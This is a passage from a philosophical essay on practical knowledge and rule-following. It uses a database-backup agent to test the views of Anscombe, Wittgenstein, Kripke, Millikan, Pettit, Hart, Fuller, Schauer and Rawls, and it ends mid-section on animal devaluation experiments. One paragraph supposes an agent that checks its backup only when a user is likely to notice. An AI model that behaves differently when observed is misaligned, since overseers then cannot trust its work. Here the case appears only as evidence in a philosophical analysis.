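The series of answers to "Why?" eventually ends. The man at the pump hopes that a new government will lead to an ideal society, but he has no clear idea how it would, so Anscombe does not count bringing about that society as a further description of what he is doing. His hope may still explain why the killing seems worthwhile to him.

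Millgram develops this into a difference between an action's purpose and its point. Someone at an amusement park is queuing to get a ticket, and getting the ticket to ride a roller coaster. If a friend asks why she wants to ride it, she answers that it is fun. Fun is what makes the ride worth taking, not a further thing she does by means of it, and anyone who then asks why a person would want to have fun has missed what the answer explained. Anscombe calls this kind of answer a desirability characterisation.

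One purpose of the backup is to make a change reversible. Part of the point is also that people rely on the records. A trainee could know that the copy lets someone undo the change but not know why anyone wants those particular records. He would know what the procedure is for but might not be able to say when it was no longer worth following.

### What different readings require of a policy

Philosophers who interpret Anscombe or adapt her ideas disagree about what practical knowledge consists of. Clark notes in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* that David Velleman and Kieran Setiya identify intentions with beliefs about what one is doing or will do. In Velleman's early version, an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment because the person wants it fulfilled.

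Michael Bratman objected that people would then be just as strongly motivated by expectations that are not intentions. Someone who expects to trip over a step does not normally intend to trip. The problem could be worse for a language model, which learned to continue text. Including the sentence "this agent usually forgets the backup" in its instructions might make it more likely to forget, even though forgetting was never its aim. A self-fulfilling expectation is therefore weak evidence of an intention in such a system.

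Paul Grice objected instead that if deciding to do something means believing without sufficient evidence that one will do it, a decision is "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Setiya answers that a person who knows how to do something may form the belief without prior evidence, because her know-how explains why the belief comes true. Clark argues that a belief always accompanies an intention but is not part of it. Levy (2018), in *Why Cognitivism?*, finds none of the standard arguments for tying intention to belief compelling.

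Campbell suggests in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge* that practical knowledge involves intention in the way that ordinary factual knowledge involves belief. An agent would then need no separate belief about its own behaviour. Schwenkler relies on Aquinas, who holds that knowledge is practical when it aims at producing something within the agent's power. In this tradition, God creates without any material, but people have to reshape things that already exist, so they can be wrong about what they are doing and may have to look to find out. Schwenkler thinks that knowledge gained by looking can still be practical if the person uses it to keep the action on course.

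| Reading | What the backup agent would need |
|---|---|
| Intention as a belief (Velleman, Setiya) | An internal state that represents the agent as making the change reversible and helps to make this true |
| Knowledge that involves intention in place of belief (Campbell) | An intention to make the change reversible, with no separate prediction that it will do so |
| Thought that aims at production (Schwenkler) | A grasp of the goal that it uses to guide its steps, including by checking the file |
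| Knowledge that rests on skill (Setiya) | The ability to produce restorable copies, so that its success is not luck |

Schwenkler's reading suits a software agent best. Such an agent acts through tools that can fail without its knowledge, so a standard that forbade it to look at the results would count careful checking against it. Skill is also relevant but isn't enough, because a small network might reliably produce restorable copies thanks to a reliable tool, without having any information about restoring them.

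### From a typed command to protected records

By 2026, few writers had applied Anscombe to AI systems. Millgram's essay concerns human action. On the AITEC podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses intentions in language models, but he asks whether the models contain internal representations that direct behaviour, support planning and carry commitment as intentions do. He finds that the representations in current models resemble intentions in some respects but not in others.

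Anscombe's series can still guide a description of what the backup agent is doing. The agent is typing a command, thereby copying the orders table, thereby making the merge reversible, and thereby protecting the records. An observer can truthfully describe a ten-line script in all four ways too. For the agent to have practical knowledge, its grasp of the later descriptions would have to contribute to its doing what the earlier ones describe.

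Suppose the agent writes a short plan before each command, and one plan reads "Back up the orders table so that we can undo the merge". The plan becomes part of the state s, so it can affect the next command. Engineers could test this by deleting the words after "table" and comparing the probabilities of the next command. To use invented numbers, the agent might run the backup with probability 0.99 either way, so the stated purpose would make no difference in the ordinary case. But if the backup file is empty, the agent might hold back the merge with probability 0.9 when the plan mentions undoing it and 0.3 when it does not. In this case, where the purpose matters most, the stated purpose would be guiding what the agent does.

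Equal probabilities in both cases would show only that the agent did not rely on the written words. An administrator may make backups for a reason she never states, and a network could likewise have an aim that does not appear in any plan.

The probabilities could also differ for the wrong reason. Philosophers of action discuss a man who intends to shake as a signal to his accomplice. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, but he does not shake intentionally. Similarly, the word "undo" in the plan might trigger a learned habit of caution without the agent using the information about the merge. Engineers could check this by changing the purpose and keeping the word, as in "Back up the orders table so that the auditors see a backup before we undo the merge". If the agent still responded to an empty file in the same way, it would probably be reacting to the word.

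Anscombe might say that these comparisons are about efficient causes, whereas she was describing the order within an action. She called it absurd to set out practical reasoning in full as if it described what goes on in someone's mind, which is a fair reason not to demand a written plan. But if an agent's grasp of the purpose never affected its steps in any circumstances, it is hard to see what would make the order its own and not just the designer's. Schwenkler's emphasis on self-guidance supplies this connection between the agent's grasp of the purpose and its steps.

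Whether the agent gives its reason before or after acting also matters less than one might think. A person can truthfully explain why she did something even if she had not put the reason into words at the time. The shopping list suggests asking instead how the agent responds when what it said it was doing doesn't match the result. Suppose the agent says it is making the merge reversible, then finds that the backup file is empty. It can change its description to "I ran the backup tool", as the detective would correct his list, or make another copy, as the shopper would go back for the butter. Making another copy is better evidence of practical knowledge, though a learned rule to retry after an empty file would produce the same response.

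A small network that cannot use language could also retry, choose another tool and leave the data alone when every tool fails. It could not answer the question "Why?", but Anscombe discusses intention in animals, which can't answer it either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers influenced by her often contrast the purposive behaviour of other animals with acting for a reason, which they think essentially involves knowing one's reason. On that view, the network's behaviour could have an aim even if the network lacked practical knowledge.

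### Whether a policy has intentions at all

A sceptic can reject this comparison by arguing that a policy has no intentions, and so nothing for practical knowledge to be about. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" lead people to see language models as more human-like than they are. That warning is a good reason not to infer an intention from a fluent explanation.

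The agent may still have an intention. Anscombe denies that we call an action intentional because of some extra feature that accompanies it. If she is right, the agent might act intentionally even if engineers found no separate component for intentions among the network's parameters. Finding a component that represents undoing the merge would not be enough to show an intention, since the agent might represent that outcome without acting for the sake of it.

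Many philosophers think of intention as a mental state, and Millgram concedes that Anscombe's arguments against this view are individually not very persuasive. If intention is a mental state, evidence about the network's internal states matters more. To have an intention, an agent would need a state that controls its behaviour, persists while it works and leads it to look for means. The sceptic can't rule this out just by pointing out that the agent is a neural network.

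### The chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, grants that language models have beliefs but argues that they have only one basic aim. He follows Dennett in holding that a system has the beliefs and desires that people can use to predict its behaviour well, provided no simpler approach would work as well. When he asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, and it told Frankish where an admirer should go to visit the town of the wedding. Crediting the model with the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv makes all three answers predictable.

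Ascribing desires is harder to justify on this approach, because an interpreter should ascribe the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs. Frankish argues that a chatbot has no needs. It does not have to sustain or reproduce itself, and it gains nothing by informing or warning anyone. A chess computer has no needs either, yet people predict its moves by supposing that it wants to play chess. He proposes that a chatbot similarly wants to play what he calls the chat game. The player has to reply to text in a way that is cooperative by the standards of human conversation, which means informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this view, language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", with many beliefs and a single goal.

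If the backup agent were playing this game, its statement that it was protecting the records would only be a suitable thing to write. It might know, as a fact, what backups are for, but its answer to "Why?" would not give its reason for running the command.

Frankish's argument is about chatbots, not agents that run commands, and he defines the game to exclude non-verbal moves such as fetching things. He says people are not just playing the game because their talk is connected to much of their other behaviour, and predicting all of it requires attributing a wider range of desires to them. People use sentences to guide what they do elsewhere, like a general who plays a war game before placing real troops. An agent whose written plan changes which files it copies has at least a simple version of this connection.

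A defender of Frankish could enlarge the chat game so that a suitable command counts as a suitable reply. In some cases, the enlarged theory still predicts different behaviour than an aim of keeping the data restorable would. Suppose the backup tool reports success, and nobody has asked the agent to test the copy or will see whether it does. An agent whose only aim is to respond suitably has little reason to restore the copy on a spare machine. If the agent regularly does so anyway, and delays its reply when the restoration fails, the aim of keeping the data restorable predicts its behaviour better. Frankish's rule against ascribing more than prediction requires would then allow that aim. If the agent checks only when a user is likely to notice, the chat game remains the better explanation.

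The two aims are compatible. Frankish allows a model to have further desires that serve its desire to play, as when a chess computer wants to capture a bishop because it wants to play chess. An agent could likewise want a restorable copy as a means to doing what the user asked. It would then be making the backup so that the data could be restored, even if that were not its final aim. Many human administrators are in the same position when they look after data for pay.

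### Acting with nothing at stake

Those administrators have lives that their pay supports, which suggests a further objection. Anscombe holds that we can keep asking someone who wants a thing what is desirable about it, until an answer shows it to be good in some way. A system with no needs might be unable to give such an answer on its own behalf. Frankish similarly thinks that people who reason have to decide which goals to pursue and whether to act on their conclusions, and that they do this in light of their needs as living things. A language model has learned to produce the sentences of human reasoning without the capacities that support that reasoning in people.

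The best reply is that an action can be worth doing without benefiting the person who does it. An administrator may back up the records of customers she will never meet, and "they would lose their pensions otherwise" fully explains why it matters. An agent with no pension of its own could represent this fact and act on it. The objector can say that the administrator cares about the customers and that nothing in the agent corresponds to caring. This may be true, but it bears on the point of the backup more than on its purpose. An agent to which nothing matters could still make a copy so that it has something to restore from.

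The difference would appear in cases where achieving a procedure's purpose no longer serves the point of having that purpose. Suppose a customer closes her account and asks the company to erase everything it holds about her. A routine backup would keep her records restorable, but she no longer wants anyone to be able to restore them. An agent that knows only that backups protect records has no reason to treat hers differently. If it also knows that the company protects records for the sake of the people who rely on them, it has a reason to leave hers out of the copy or to ask someone first.

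## Following a rule and grasping its point

A company may instruct its agent to run the backup tool before every change, rather than let it decide whose records to leave out of a copy. If the agent always runs the tool as instructed, is it following the rule, and must it know the rule's purpose to follow it? Philosophers have written far more about the first question, but the answer to the second depends partly on what following a rule involves.

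### Agreeing with a rule and following it

Behaviour agrees with a rule if it is what the rule requires, whatever produced it. If a man eats nothing on Fridays because his canteen is closed, his behaviour agrees with a rule of fasting on Fridays, but he isn't following the rule, because it isn't why he goes without food. Any behaviour agrees with countless rules that had no part in producing it. The backup agent's behaviour agrees with "Before a change, run the backup tool" and equally with "Before a change, warm the disk slightly", because running the tool also warms the disk.

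According to Hintikka, in *The Rule-Following Problem Problem and Its Solution*, Ludwig Wittgenstein at first held that someone acts because of a rule only if a physical expression of the rule plays a part in the action. He imagined people who use colour words only by comparing objects with the samples on a chart, so that the chart guides what they say. A language model with the backup rule in its written instructions could follow the rule in this sense, provided the sentence stating it helps to produce the command. A small network trained only by reward never receives such a sentence.

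Hintikka thinks that Wittgenstein later despaired of explaining how a written rule guides anyone, and appealed instead to the whole practice in which people learn to use it. Hintikka himself distinguishes knowing how one quantity depends on another from knowing which mathematical function describes that dependence. A scientist can plot the curve without knowing the function. Acting in agreement with a rule is like tracing the curve. An engineer who has recorded the agent's command in a thousand situations is in the same position as the scientist, because the record does not identify the rule.

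### The pupil who adds two

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known example of this difficulty. A teacher trains a pupil to continue number series and tests him on numbers up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to continue the series "+2" beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples does not help, because they fit both what he did and what the teacher wanted. He seems to have taken the order to mean that he should add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, with a bigger step after each further thousand.

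The number of rules that fit a set of examples grows quickly with the number of cases the examples leave out. Suppose an agent's training records show the right command for every routine situation but omit ten unusual ones, each with two possible commands. Then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules fit all the records, and any two of them give different commands in at least one unusual situation.

Saul Kripke turned the example into a general sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives his definition of a function called quus, written ⊕:

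x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Everything she has written with the sign "+" fits both functions.

| Problem | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

A woman answers 125 to "68 + 57". A sceptic says that if she wants to use "+" as she always has, she should answer 5, because she has always meant quus, a different function that gives 5 for these numbers. He asks what fact about her made "+" stand for addition rather than quus. He accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and he grants her a perfect memory of everything she has done and thought.

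She might reply that she learned a general instruction for adding, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. The sceptic can similarly reinterpret "count" so that it matches ordinary counting only for small heaps, and can do the same to any further instruction. Wittgenstein concludes that interpretations "by themselves do not determine meaning".

### Why dispositions don't settle the matter

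A natural answer is that she meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum, even for problems nobody had set her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three difficulties for it.

A person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers fits all her dispositions. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break even in places it could never reach, such as Alpha Centauri, and that a person may similarly have a disposition that extends to enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could remain the same glass there, whereas the person would need a very different kind of brain to add those numbers.

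People can also be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to "19 + 19". We want to say that he is adding badly. But if his dispositions determine what he means by "+", he is correctly computing a different function, addition without carrying.

The third difficulty is that a person's disposition to answer a certain way doesn't establish that she should answer that way, as a rule would. If she means plus, she should answer 125 even when she is too tired to get it right.

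A trained network makes the first difficulty less pressing. Its parameters determine π for every input it can accept, so engineers can present an unusual case and compute what the agent would do. The problem of error remains, because the same probabilities fit different rules. If the agent runs the backup tool in 99 per cent of cases, the missing 1 per cent could be failures to follow "always run the tool" or perfect compliance with "run it 99 times in a hundred". If it overwrites the only good copy by running the tool, it may be breaking the rule "keep a restorable copy" or obeying the rule "run the tool".

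Jared Warren has tried to defend the dispositional account of meaning by counting only the dispositions a person shows in normal conditions, when she is sober and clear-headed. For a network, normal conditions might mean that the hardware works and the inputs are intact. But someone who meant quus could be clear-headed and still reliably give the sum, which would make her reliably wrong. To exclude this case, the definition of normal conditions would apparently have to require that she means plus. A network that overwrites good copies on perfect hardware raises the same problem.

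Choosing the simplest rule may give the wrong standard for judging an agent's mistakes. David Lewis argued that adding is a more natural thing to intend than quadding, because quadding involves an arbitrary break. Training methods may favour simple functions too, which would help an engineer predict what a network will do next. But the simplest rule that fits the agent's training may well be "run the tool", although its designers wanted restorable copies.

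Wittgenstein remarks that people use a drawing of a machine to represent a movement, and forget that real parts can bend, break or melt. Calling a bent part a malfunction requires already knowing how the machine ought to move. Designers can supply that standard for a network, but it would then be the designers' rather than the network's. The most relevant replies to Kripke look for a standard that belongs to whoever follows the rule.

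### Patterns and unexpressed purposes

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described pattern-governed behaviour, which falls between accidental agreement with a rule and deliberate obedience to it. According to his 1974 definition, which Auerbach quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, such behaviour has its pattern because training reinforced the tendency to produce the pattern and weakened tendencies to depart from it. The learner need not intend the pattern. Sellars needed this category to explain how anyone learns a first language, since a child can't consult the rules of a language before she has one.

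Sellars also separated rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to chime on the hour, but it can't act, so its owner has to mend it if it doesn't. Similarly, a small child ought to call grass green, and the adults who know this rule correct her when she doesn't. Later she learns to correct herself and others.

The behaviour of a network trained by reward fits the definition of pattern-governed behaviour almost exactly. The network is in the position of the small child, whose trainers know the rule. To reach the adult's position, it would have to treat departures from the rule as mistakes to correct. A language model might do this by noticing from another agent's log that a backup is missing and making one. Neither position requires it to know why backups matter, since children learn to correct each other's grammar without being able to say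 what the grammar is for.

Sellars's definition explains why a pattern exists, but many patterns can describe the same reinforced behaviour. Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) uses evolutionary history to choose between them. A male hoverfly catches a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. Millikan calls this a proximal rule, which serves the distal rule of catching females. The fly expresses neither rule, but following both is among his biological purposes, because ancestors that behaved this way caught females and had offspring.

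Someone could invent a "quoverfly" rule that differs from the proximal rule only for a narrow range of speeds at which no female has ever flown. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest a version under which the fly should destroy itself at those speeds. This rule also fits every past successful chase. Millikan replies that matching that rule is not why the male's ancestors succeeded, so he has no biological purpose to follow it. Similarly, a person who answers 5 to "68 + 57" would be failing to do something she has a purpose to do.

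This answer provides a standard of error that dispositions could not. A fly that turns at the wrong angle has made a mistake even if an injury makes it turn that way every time. Millikan also allows for purposes that come from an individual's own learning, as when a rat's bad experience with soap explains why it now avoids soap. So a trained network could also have purposes of this kind.

Oddly, Millikan's criterion gives the two agents different purposes even though their parameters are identical, because different rewards gave them different selected functions. If both carry on after an empty file appears, only the one rewarded for restorable copies has failed in its purpose. Her account can therefore count an agent as mistaken even when the agent has no information that would help it notice the mistake.

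A policy's training history may also be less definite than the hoverfly example suggests. Suppose human raters gave the rewards after glancing at the agent's log. In every rewarded run, the backup may have protected data, produced a file and left a log that looked responsible. To find out which of these explains the reward, one would have to know what the raters would have done if the log had looked responsible but the file had been missing.

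### Agreement and correction

Kripke proposed, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we stop looking for a fact about the individual. A community may say that Jones means plus if his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes look like ordinary ones. Talking this way is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does. Boghossian objected that the proposal replaces facts about rules with a further rule about when to say that someone means plus. If there are no facts about following rules, there is also no fact about whether the community is following this further rule.

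Wittgenstein said that a person goes by a signpost only if there is a custom of using signposts. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Sellars, also holds that rules have a social dimension.

An agent trained by imitation would easily meet Kripke's condition in routine cases, and so would a nightly script. The condition works better for people, who tend to react alike in cases that nobody has tested. A network could match every administrator on ordinary backups and then treat the overwritten copy as none of them would. Its act would still be a mistake by the standard of the administrators' practice, even if the agent cannot apply that standard itself.

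In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit argues that following a rule means consciously and intentionally trying to conform to it, while realising that the attempt may fail. A pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors does not qualify, and neither would a robot built to do the same. Pettit is willing to say that both believe a particular door is triangular, but he thinks they can't attend to triangularity itself, so they can't try to get it right.

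To explain how people could have acquired this ability, he imagines creatures much like us that do not yet follow rules. If they hunt and gather together, they have to think about kinds of animals and plants as well as individual ones, and they have reason to name the kinds. Suppose they call one kind of animal a "tigroo". At first, each of them says "tigroo" whenever an animal seems to him to be one. Nobody can judge his own use of the word to be mistaken, because his reaction is his only standard.

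Teaching changes this because a teacher and a pupil assume they are trying to recognise the same kind of animal. So if they disagree about one, one of them must have made a mistake. They look for a cause, such as distance or poor eyesight, and often rely on what most other people say. They rely on others to find out whether the animal is a tigroo, not merely to avoid an argument.

A language model could do much of what grasping a rule's point requires. It can discuss restorable copies even when it has none to inspect. If another agent calls a backup unusable, the model can check whether it has seen only part of the log, then revise its verdict. By contrast, a small network that treats every file above a certain size as a good backup can't be wrong by its own standard, however reliable it is.

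Pettit's demand for conscious control is harder to assess, since nobody has established whether language models are conscious. He does not require conscious attention at every step. A cowboy who sings as he rides behind his cattle still controls where they go if he would step in when one strayed. Pettit calls this standby control. But he thinks it is possible only for someone who can also take conscious control, so an agent that merely reacted to warning signs would not fully meet his demand.

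Pettit's story also gives purpose a role that the other replies mostly leave out. His creatures notice particular kinds of plants because they want to eat some and avoid others. Shared aims help them pick out one pattern from all those that fit their past experience. Similarly, a pupil who knows that a shopkeeper adds prices so that customers pay for everything they take has good reason to answer 125.

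Teachers and engineers need to know which of several likely rules a learner has picked up, and a purpose that they and the learner both understand in the ordinary way can rule out many of them. Appealing to a purpose does not refute Kripke's sceptic, who can reinterpret "everything they take" as easily as "plus", but teachers and engineers seldom need to refute him.

### The point of a rule

Wittgenstein considers a different use of purpose when he asks which features of a game are essential. Draughts players mark a king by stacking one piece on another, but this hardly seems essential to the game. He is inclined to say that a game "has not only rules but also a point". His "point" is broader than Millgram's and includes what the rules are meant to achieve.

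Suppose the rules of chess required players to draw lots with the two kings before each game. If the rules define the game, drawing lots is as essential to it as the way a bishop moves, but most players would not see the point. A rule that they must turn each piece round three times before moving it would puzzle them too. Wittgenstein imagines them wondering whether its purpose is to stop people from moving without thinking.

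A player who knows why a rule requires him to turn each piece three times understands more about the rule than one who doesn't. If he injured his hand, he could reasonably ask to count to ten instead, and his opponent could see why this was a good substitute. But a player with no idea of the purpose could still turn every piece three times, and correct himself when he noticed he had turned one only twice, so it would be strange to deny that he was following the rule.

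The backup rule has inessential features as well. For example, the tool may start each file's name with the date. An agent that knows the purpose of the rule can accept a different name if the naming function breaks, but it has no reason to accept an empty file with the right name. An agent that knows only the steps can recognize both as departures from the usual result, but has no basis for treating them differently.

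### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued about whether people can apply a rule's words without considering its purpose. In his 1958 article *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is less clear. Hart said that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases. Judges can rely on the words' meaning in the core, but in the penumbra they have to consider something else, such as the rule's aims.

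Lon Fuller replied in the same year, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, that purpose matters in core cases too. In his example, local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule forbids the memorial.

Fuller's second example is a law against sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger was asleep, but if the law is meant to stop people from using the station as lodging, the second man is the more plausible offender.

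Both kinds of case arise with backups. It is unclear whether rebuilding an index, a lookup table that the database can regenerate from its records, counts as a "change" that requires a backup. This case is in the penumbra, and the rule's purpose helps to settle it, because the records are not at risk. The tool that is about to overwrite the only good copy resembles Fuller's truck, because the rule's words require running it, but doing so causes the loss the rule was meant to prevent.

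Purposes can be indeterminate too. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that lawmakers can't foresee every case, and may not have chosen between aims that conflict only in a case they didn't foresee. Those who banned vehicles from the park may never have asked whether they would give up some quiet so that children could drive electric toy cars. The managers who wrote the backup rule may likewise never have thought about customers who want their records erased. If so, even an agent that knew everything the managers had in mind would not have an answer, and someone would have to decide.

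### When a rule and its justification disagree

Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that someone who always looks to a rule's purpose is not treating it as a rule. This challenges the suggestion in Fuller's examples that a good follower of rules always does so. A restaurant may ban dogs to spare its customers annoyance. The ban covers too much, since it excludes a quiet guide dog, and too little, since it allows shouting diners. If the owner admits every harmless dog and ejects every noisy person, she is acting directly on her aim of preventing annoyance, and the ban makes no difference to what she does.

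For Schauer, following a rule means giving its terms some weight even when they lead to a worse result than acting directly on the rule's justification would. This can be reasonable because people misjudge cases, others need to predict what they will do, and an institution may not want every employee to decide which exceptions to make. The lecture notes on Millikan make a similar point about language, that speakers should follow the proximal rules even though these sometimes mislead them.

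The rule "Run the backup tool before every change" covers too much because it includes scratch databases. It also covers too little because it doesn't apply when a failing disk puts the records at risk but nobody has requested a change.

Whether an agent should reconsider a rule's purpose each time it applies the rule depends partly on how often it misjudges cases. In an invented example, an agent handles 10,000 changes, and running the tool is wrong for 20 of them. An agent that always runs the tool makes 20 mistakes. One that considers the purpose each time and errs in 1 per cent of cases makes 100. If all mistakes are equally serious, it would have to err in fewer than 0.2 per cent of cases to do better than the simple rule.

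Pettit's standby control suggests a third policy. The agent runs the tool by habit but reconsiders when it notices a warning sign, such as an unreadable database or a file the tool is about to replace. Suppose these signs appear in 50 cases, including 18 of the 20 exceptions, and the agent misjudges 10 per cent of the 50. It makes seven mistakes, five in those cases and two in the exceptions without a warning sign. The agent needs some sensitivity to the purpose to know which signs matter, but it follows the rule without further thought in the other 9,950 cases.

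John Rawls drew a related distinction in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. In his example, a father tells his son that a judge jailed a man because the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father answers that it protects the public. The legislator who designs the practice needs the second answer. The judge convicts the man because he broke the law, without calculating whether the conviction will benefit the public.

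Rawls contrasted two ways of understanding rules. On the summary view, a rule is a generalization about what has usually turned out best, so anyone may depart from it when a case looks different. On the practice view, the rules define an activity and come before particular acts within it. A baseball batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood what a strike is. Similarly, someone who makes a promise gives up the right to decide whether to keep it simply by what would be best.

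Rawls thought that each view fits some rules. A lone administrator's rule to back up her own files fits the first view, since she made the rule from experience and can suspend it for a scratch database. A bank's rule that nobody may alter accounts without a logged backup is closer to the second. An employee who knows what backups are for may still have no authority to skip one.

Such an employee does better if she also knows why the bank has a strict rule instead of leaving the matter to her judgement. Perhaps past employees were too confident that a change was safe. Guarding against that overconfidence is a purpose of the rule, distinct from the purpose of making a backup. An agent that knew only why backups are made might skip one to save time whenever a change seemed harmless. If it also knew why the rule was strict, it could see that its own confidence was not a good reason for an exception.

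### The only good copy

Following a backup rule and serving its purpose seem to conflict when the live data are already corrupt and the backup tool reuses one file name. Running the tool would overwrite the only copy that could restore the data, but refusing to run it looks like the case-by-case judgement that a strict rule is meant to exclude.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the agent can use its knowledge of the purpose to choose between actions that the rule allows. "Run the backup tool before every change" forbids a change without a backup, but it does not oblige the agent to make the change, so the agent can leave things as they are and ask a colleague what to do. If the wording is "Make a backup before every change", the agent may also be free to write the new copy under another name.

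Suppose instead that the company has ordered the change for tonight and insists on the standard tool and file name. The agent then can't both follow its instructions and protect the copy. If a delay does 1 unit of harm, losing the copy does 500, and p is the probability that the live data are corrupt, the expected harm is 500p from running the tool and 1 from waiting. Considering only these harms, the agent should wait whenever p is above 0.002.

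With a scratch database, the same figures give the agent reason to be cautious about skipping the backup. Skipping it saves a little time, say one unit, but loses 500 if someone later needs the copy, so the agent should skip it only if the chance of that is below 0.002. A company could therefore sensibly let its agents stop whenever they suspect that a backup would do harm, but forbid them to go ahead without one. An agent that knew the purpose of the backup would have good reason to accept both parts of that policy.

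The company's instructions also affect what an observer can conclude from an overwritten copy. An agent forbidden to stop might understand the danger and run the tool anyway, as a soldier may carry out an order he thinks is a mistake. Its obedience would be worrying, but would not show that it did not know what the copy was for. If the agent knows it may stop and ask, but still overwrites the copy after reading that the live data are corrupt, that is much stronger evidence that it does not grasp the copy's purpose or does not act on it.

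### Does following a rule require knowing its purpose?

The strongest argument that following a rule does not require grasping its point begins with how people apply rules to particular situations. On a model that Boghossian and Crispin Wright discuss, a person accepts a rule, recognises that the circumstances call for it and infers what to do. Boghossian points out that inference itself involves following a rule, so if every case required another inference, nobody could ever begin. Alexander Miller replies that a trained person can apply a rule directly, without a further step. Wittgenstein makes a similar point when he writes that once his justifications run out, "my spade is turned".

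The same regress arises for purposes. To use the purpose of a backup, the agent has to judge whether this file would allow someone to restore the data, and it can judge wrongly. If judging correctly always required knowing a further purpose, applying that purpose would require knowing another, and so on. At some point the agent must be able to meet a standard without first knowing what the standard is for. The chess player who turns each piece three times and a new employee on her first morning both meet standards in this way.

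The strongest opposing argument is that some rules can't be understood without their purpose. A backup is a copy kept for restoring data. Someone who doesn't know this may recognise the usual file, but she can't reliably tell a good backup from a file that merely looks like one. She can follow "Make a backup" only by treating it as another way of saying "Run this tool". Many everyday rules are like this, because words such as "tool", "shelter" and "repair" are defined partly by purpose.

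This argument is convincing for rules of that kind, but it does not extend to all rules or to everything about their purpose. The employee needs to know that the copy is for restoring data, but not why customers care about the records or why her employer made the rule so strict. Following a rule requires knowing its purpose only when the purpose is part of the rule's content. In general, it requires a standard that the follower can fall short of and, if Pettit is right, some ability to notice and correct such failures.

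The instruction "Make a backup before every change" doesn't determine which rule a policy follows. The policy may have learned to make restorable copies or only to run the backup tool, and in routine cases both rules require the same command. They differ when the tool writes an empty file or is about to overwrite the only good copy. A policy that follows the first rule will try to fix or prevent the problem, while one that follows the second will run the tool and continue.

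## Tests that change the value or the effect of the outcome

A rat that presses a lever for food raises much the same doubt as an agent that runs a backup tool. The rat may press because it wants the food and has learned that the lever delivers it, or the sight of the lever may trigger a movement that food strengthened in the past. Under ordinary conditions the rat presses in either case, so psychologists change something about the food and see whether the pressing changes.

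### Goal-directed action and habit

The lecture notes *Instrumental Actions* quote the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's 2016 definition of a goal-directed action. Such an action depends on two representations, one of the causal relationship between the action and its outcome and one of the outcome's current value. Together, these must make the action a reasonable way of getting the outcome. The two representations correspond roughly to a belief and a desire.

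A habit is a connection between a stimulus and an action. Reward strengthens the connection, and once it is strong enough, the stimulus alone causes the action. The connection's strength depends on past rewards, not on what the animal now wants or believes the action will do.

According to the notes, a habitual action still happens in order to bring about an outcome, because the connection strengthened when the action produced that outcome. The outcome is the action's purpose only in the sense of a selected function.

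### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually create such an aversion away from the lever, by making the animal sick after it eats. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

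The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the other group. Feeling sick can't explain the difference, since both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong.

The last stage has to run without food. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat with a pure habit would get a pellet that now disgusted it and press less the next time, so ordinary reinforcement would explain the decline. Without pellets, both groups learn only that the lever has stopped working, which can't make one group press less than the other. The rats have learned in one place that the lever brings a certain food and in another that this food is bad, but they have never pressed the lever and gotten something bad. To press less, they have to combine the two lessons.

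Habits appear with longer training. In a 1982 experiment by Adams, devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses but not in rats that had made 500. Other experimenters devalue food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour they had worked for than after 45 minutes of access to another flavour.

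### Changing what the action does

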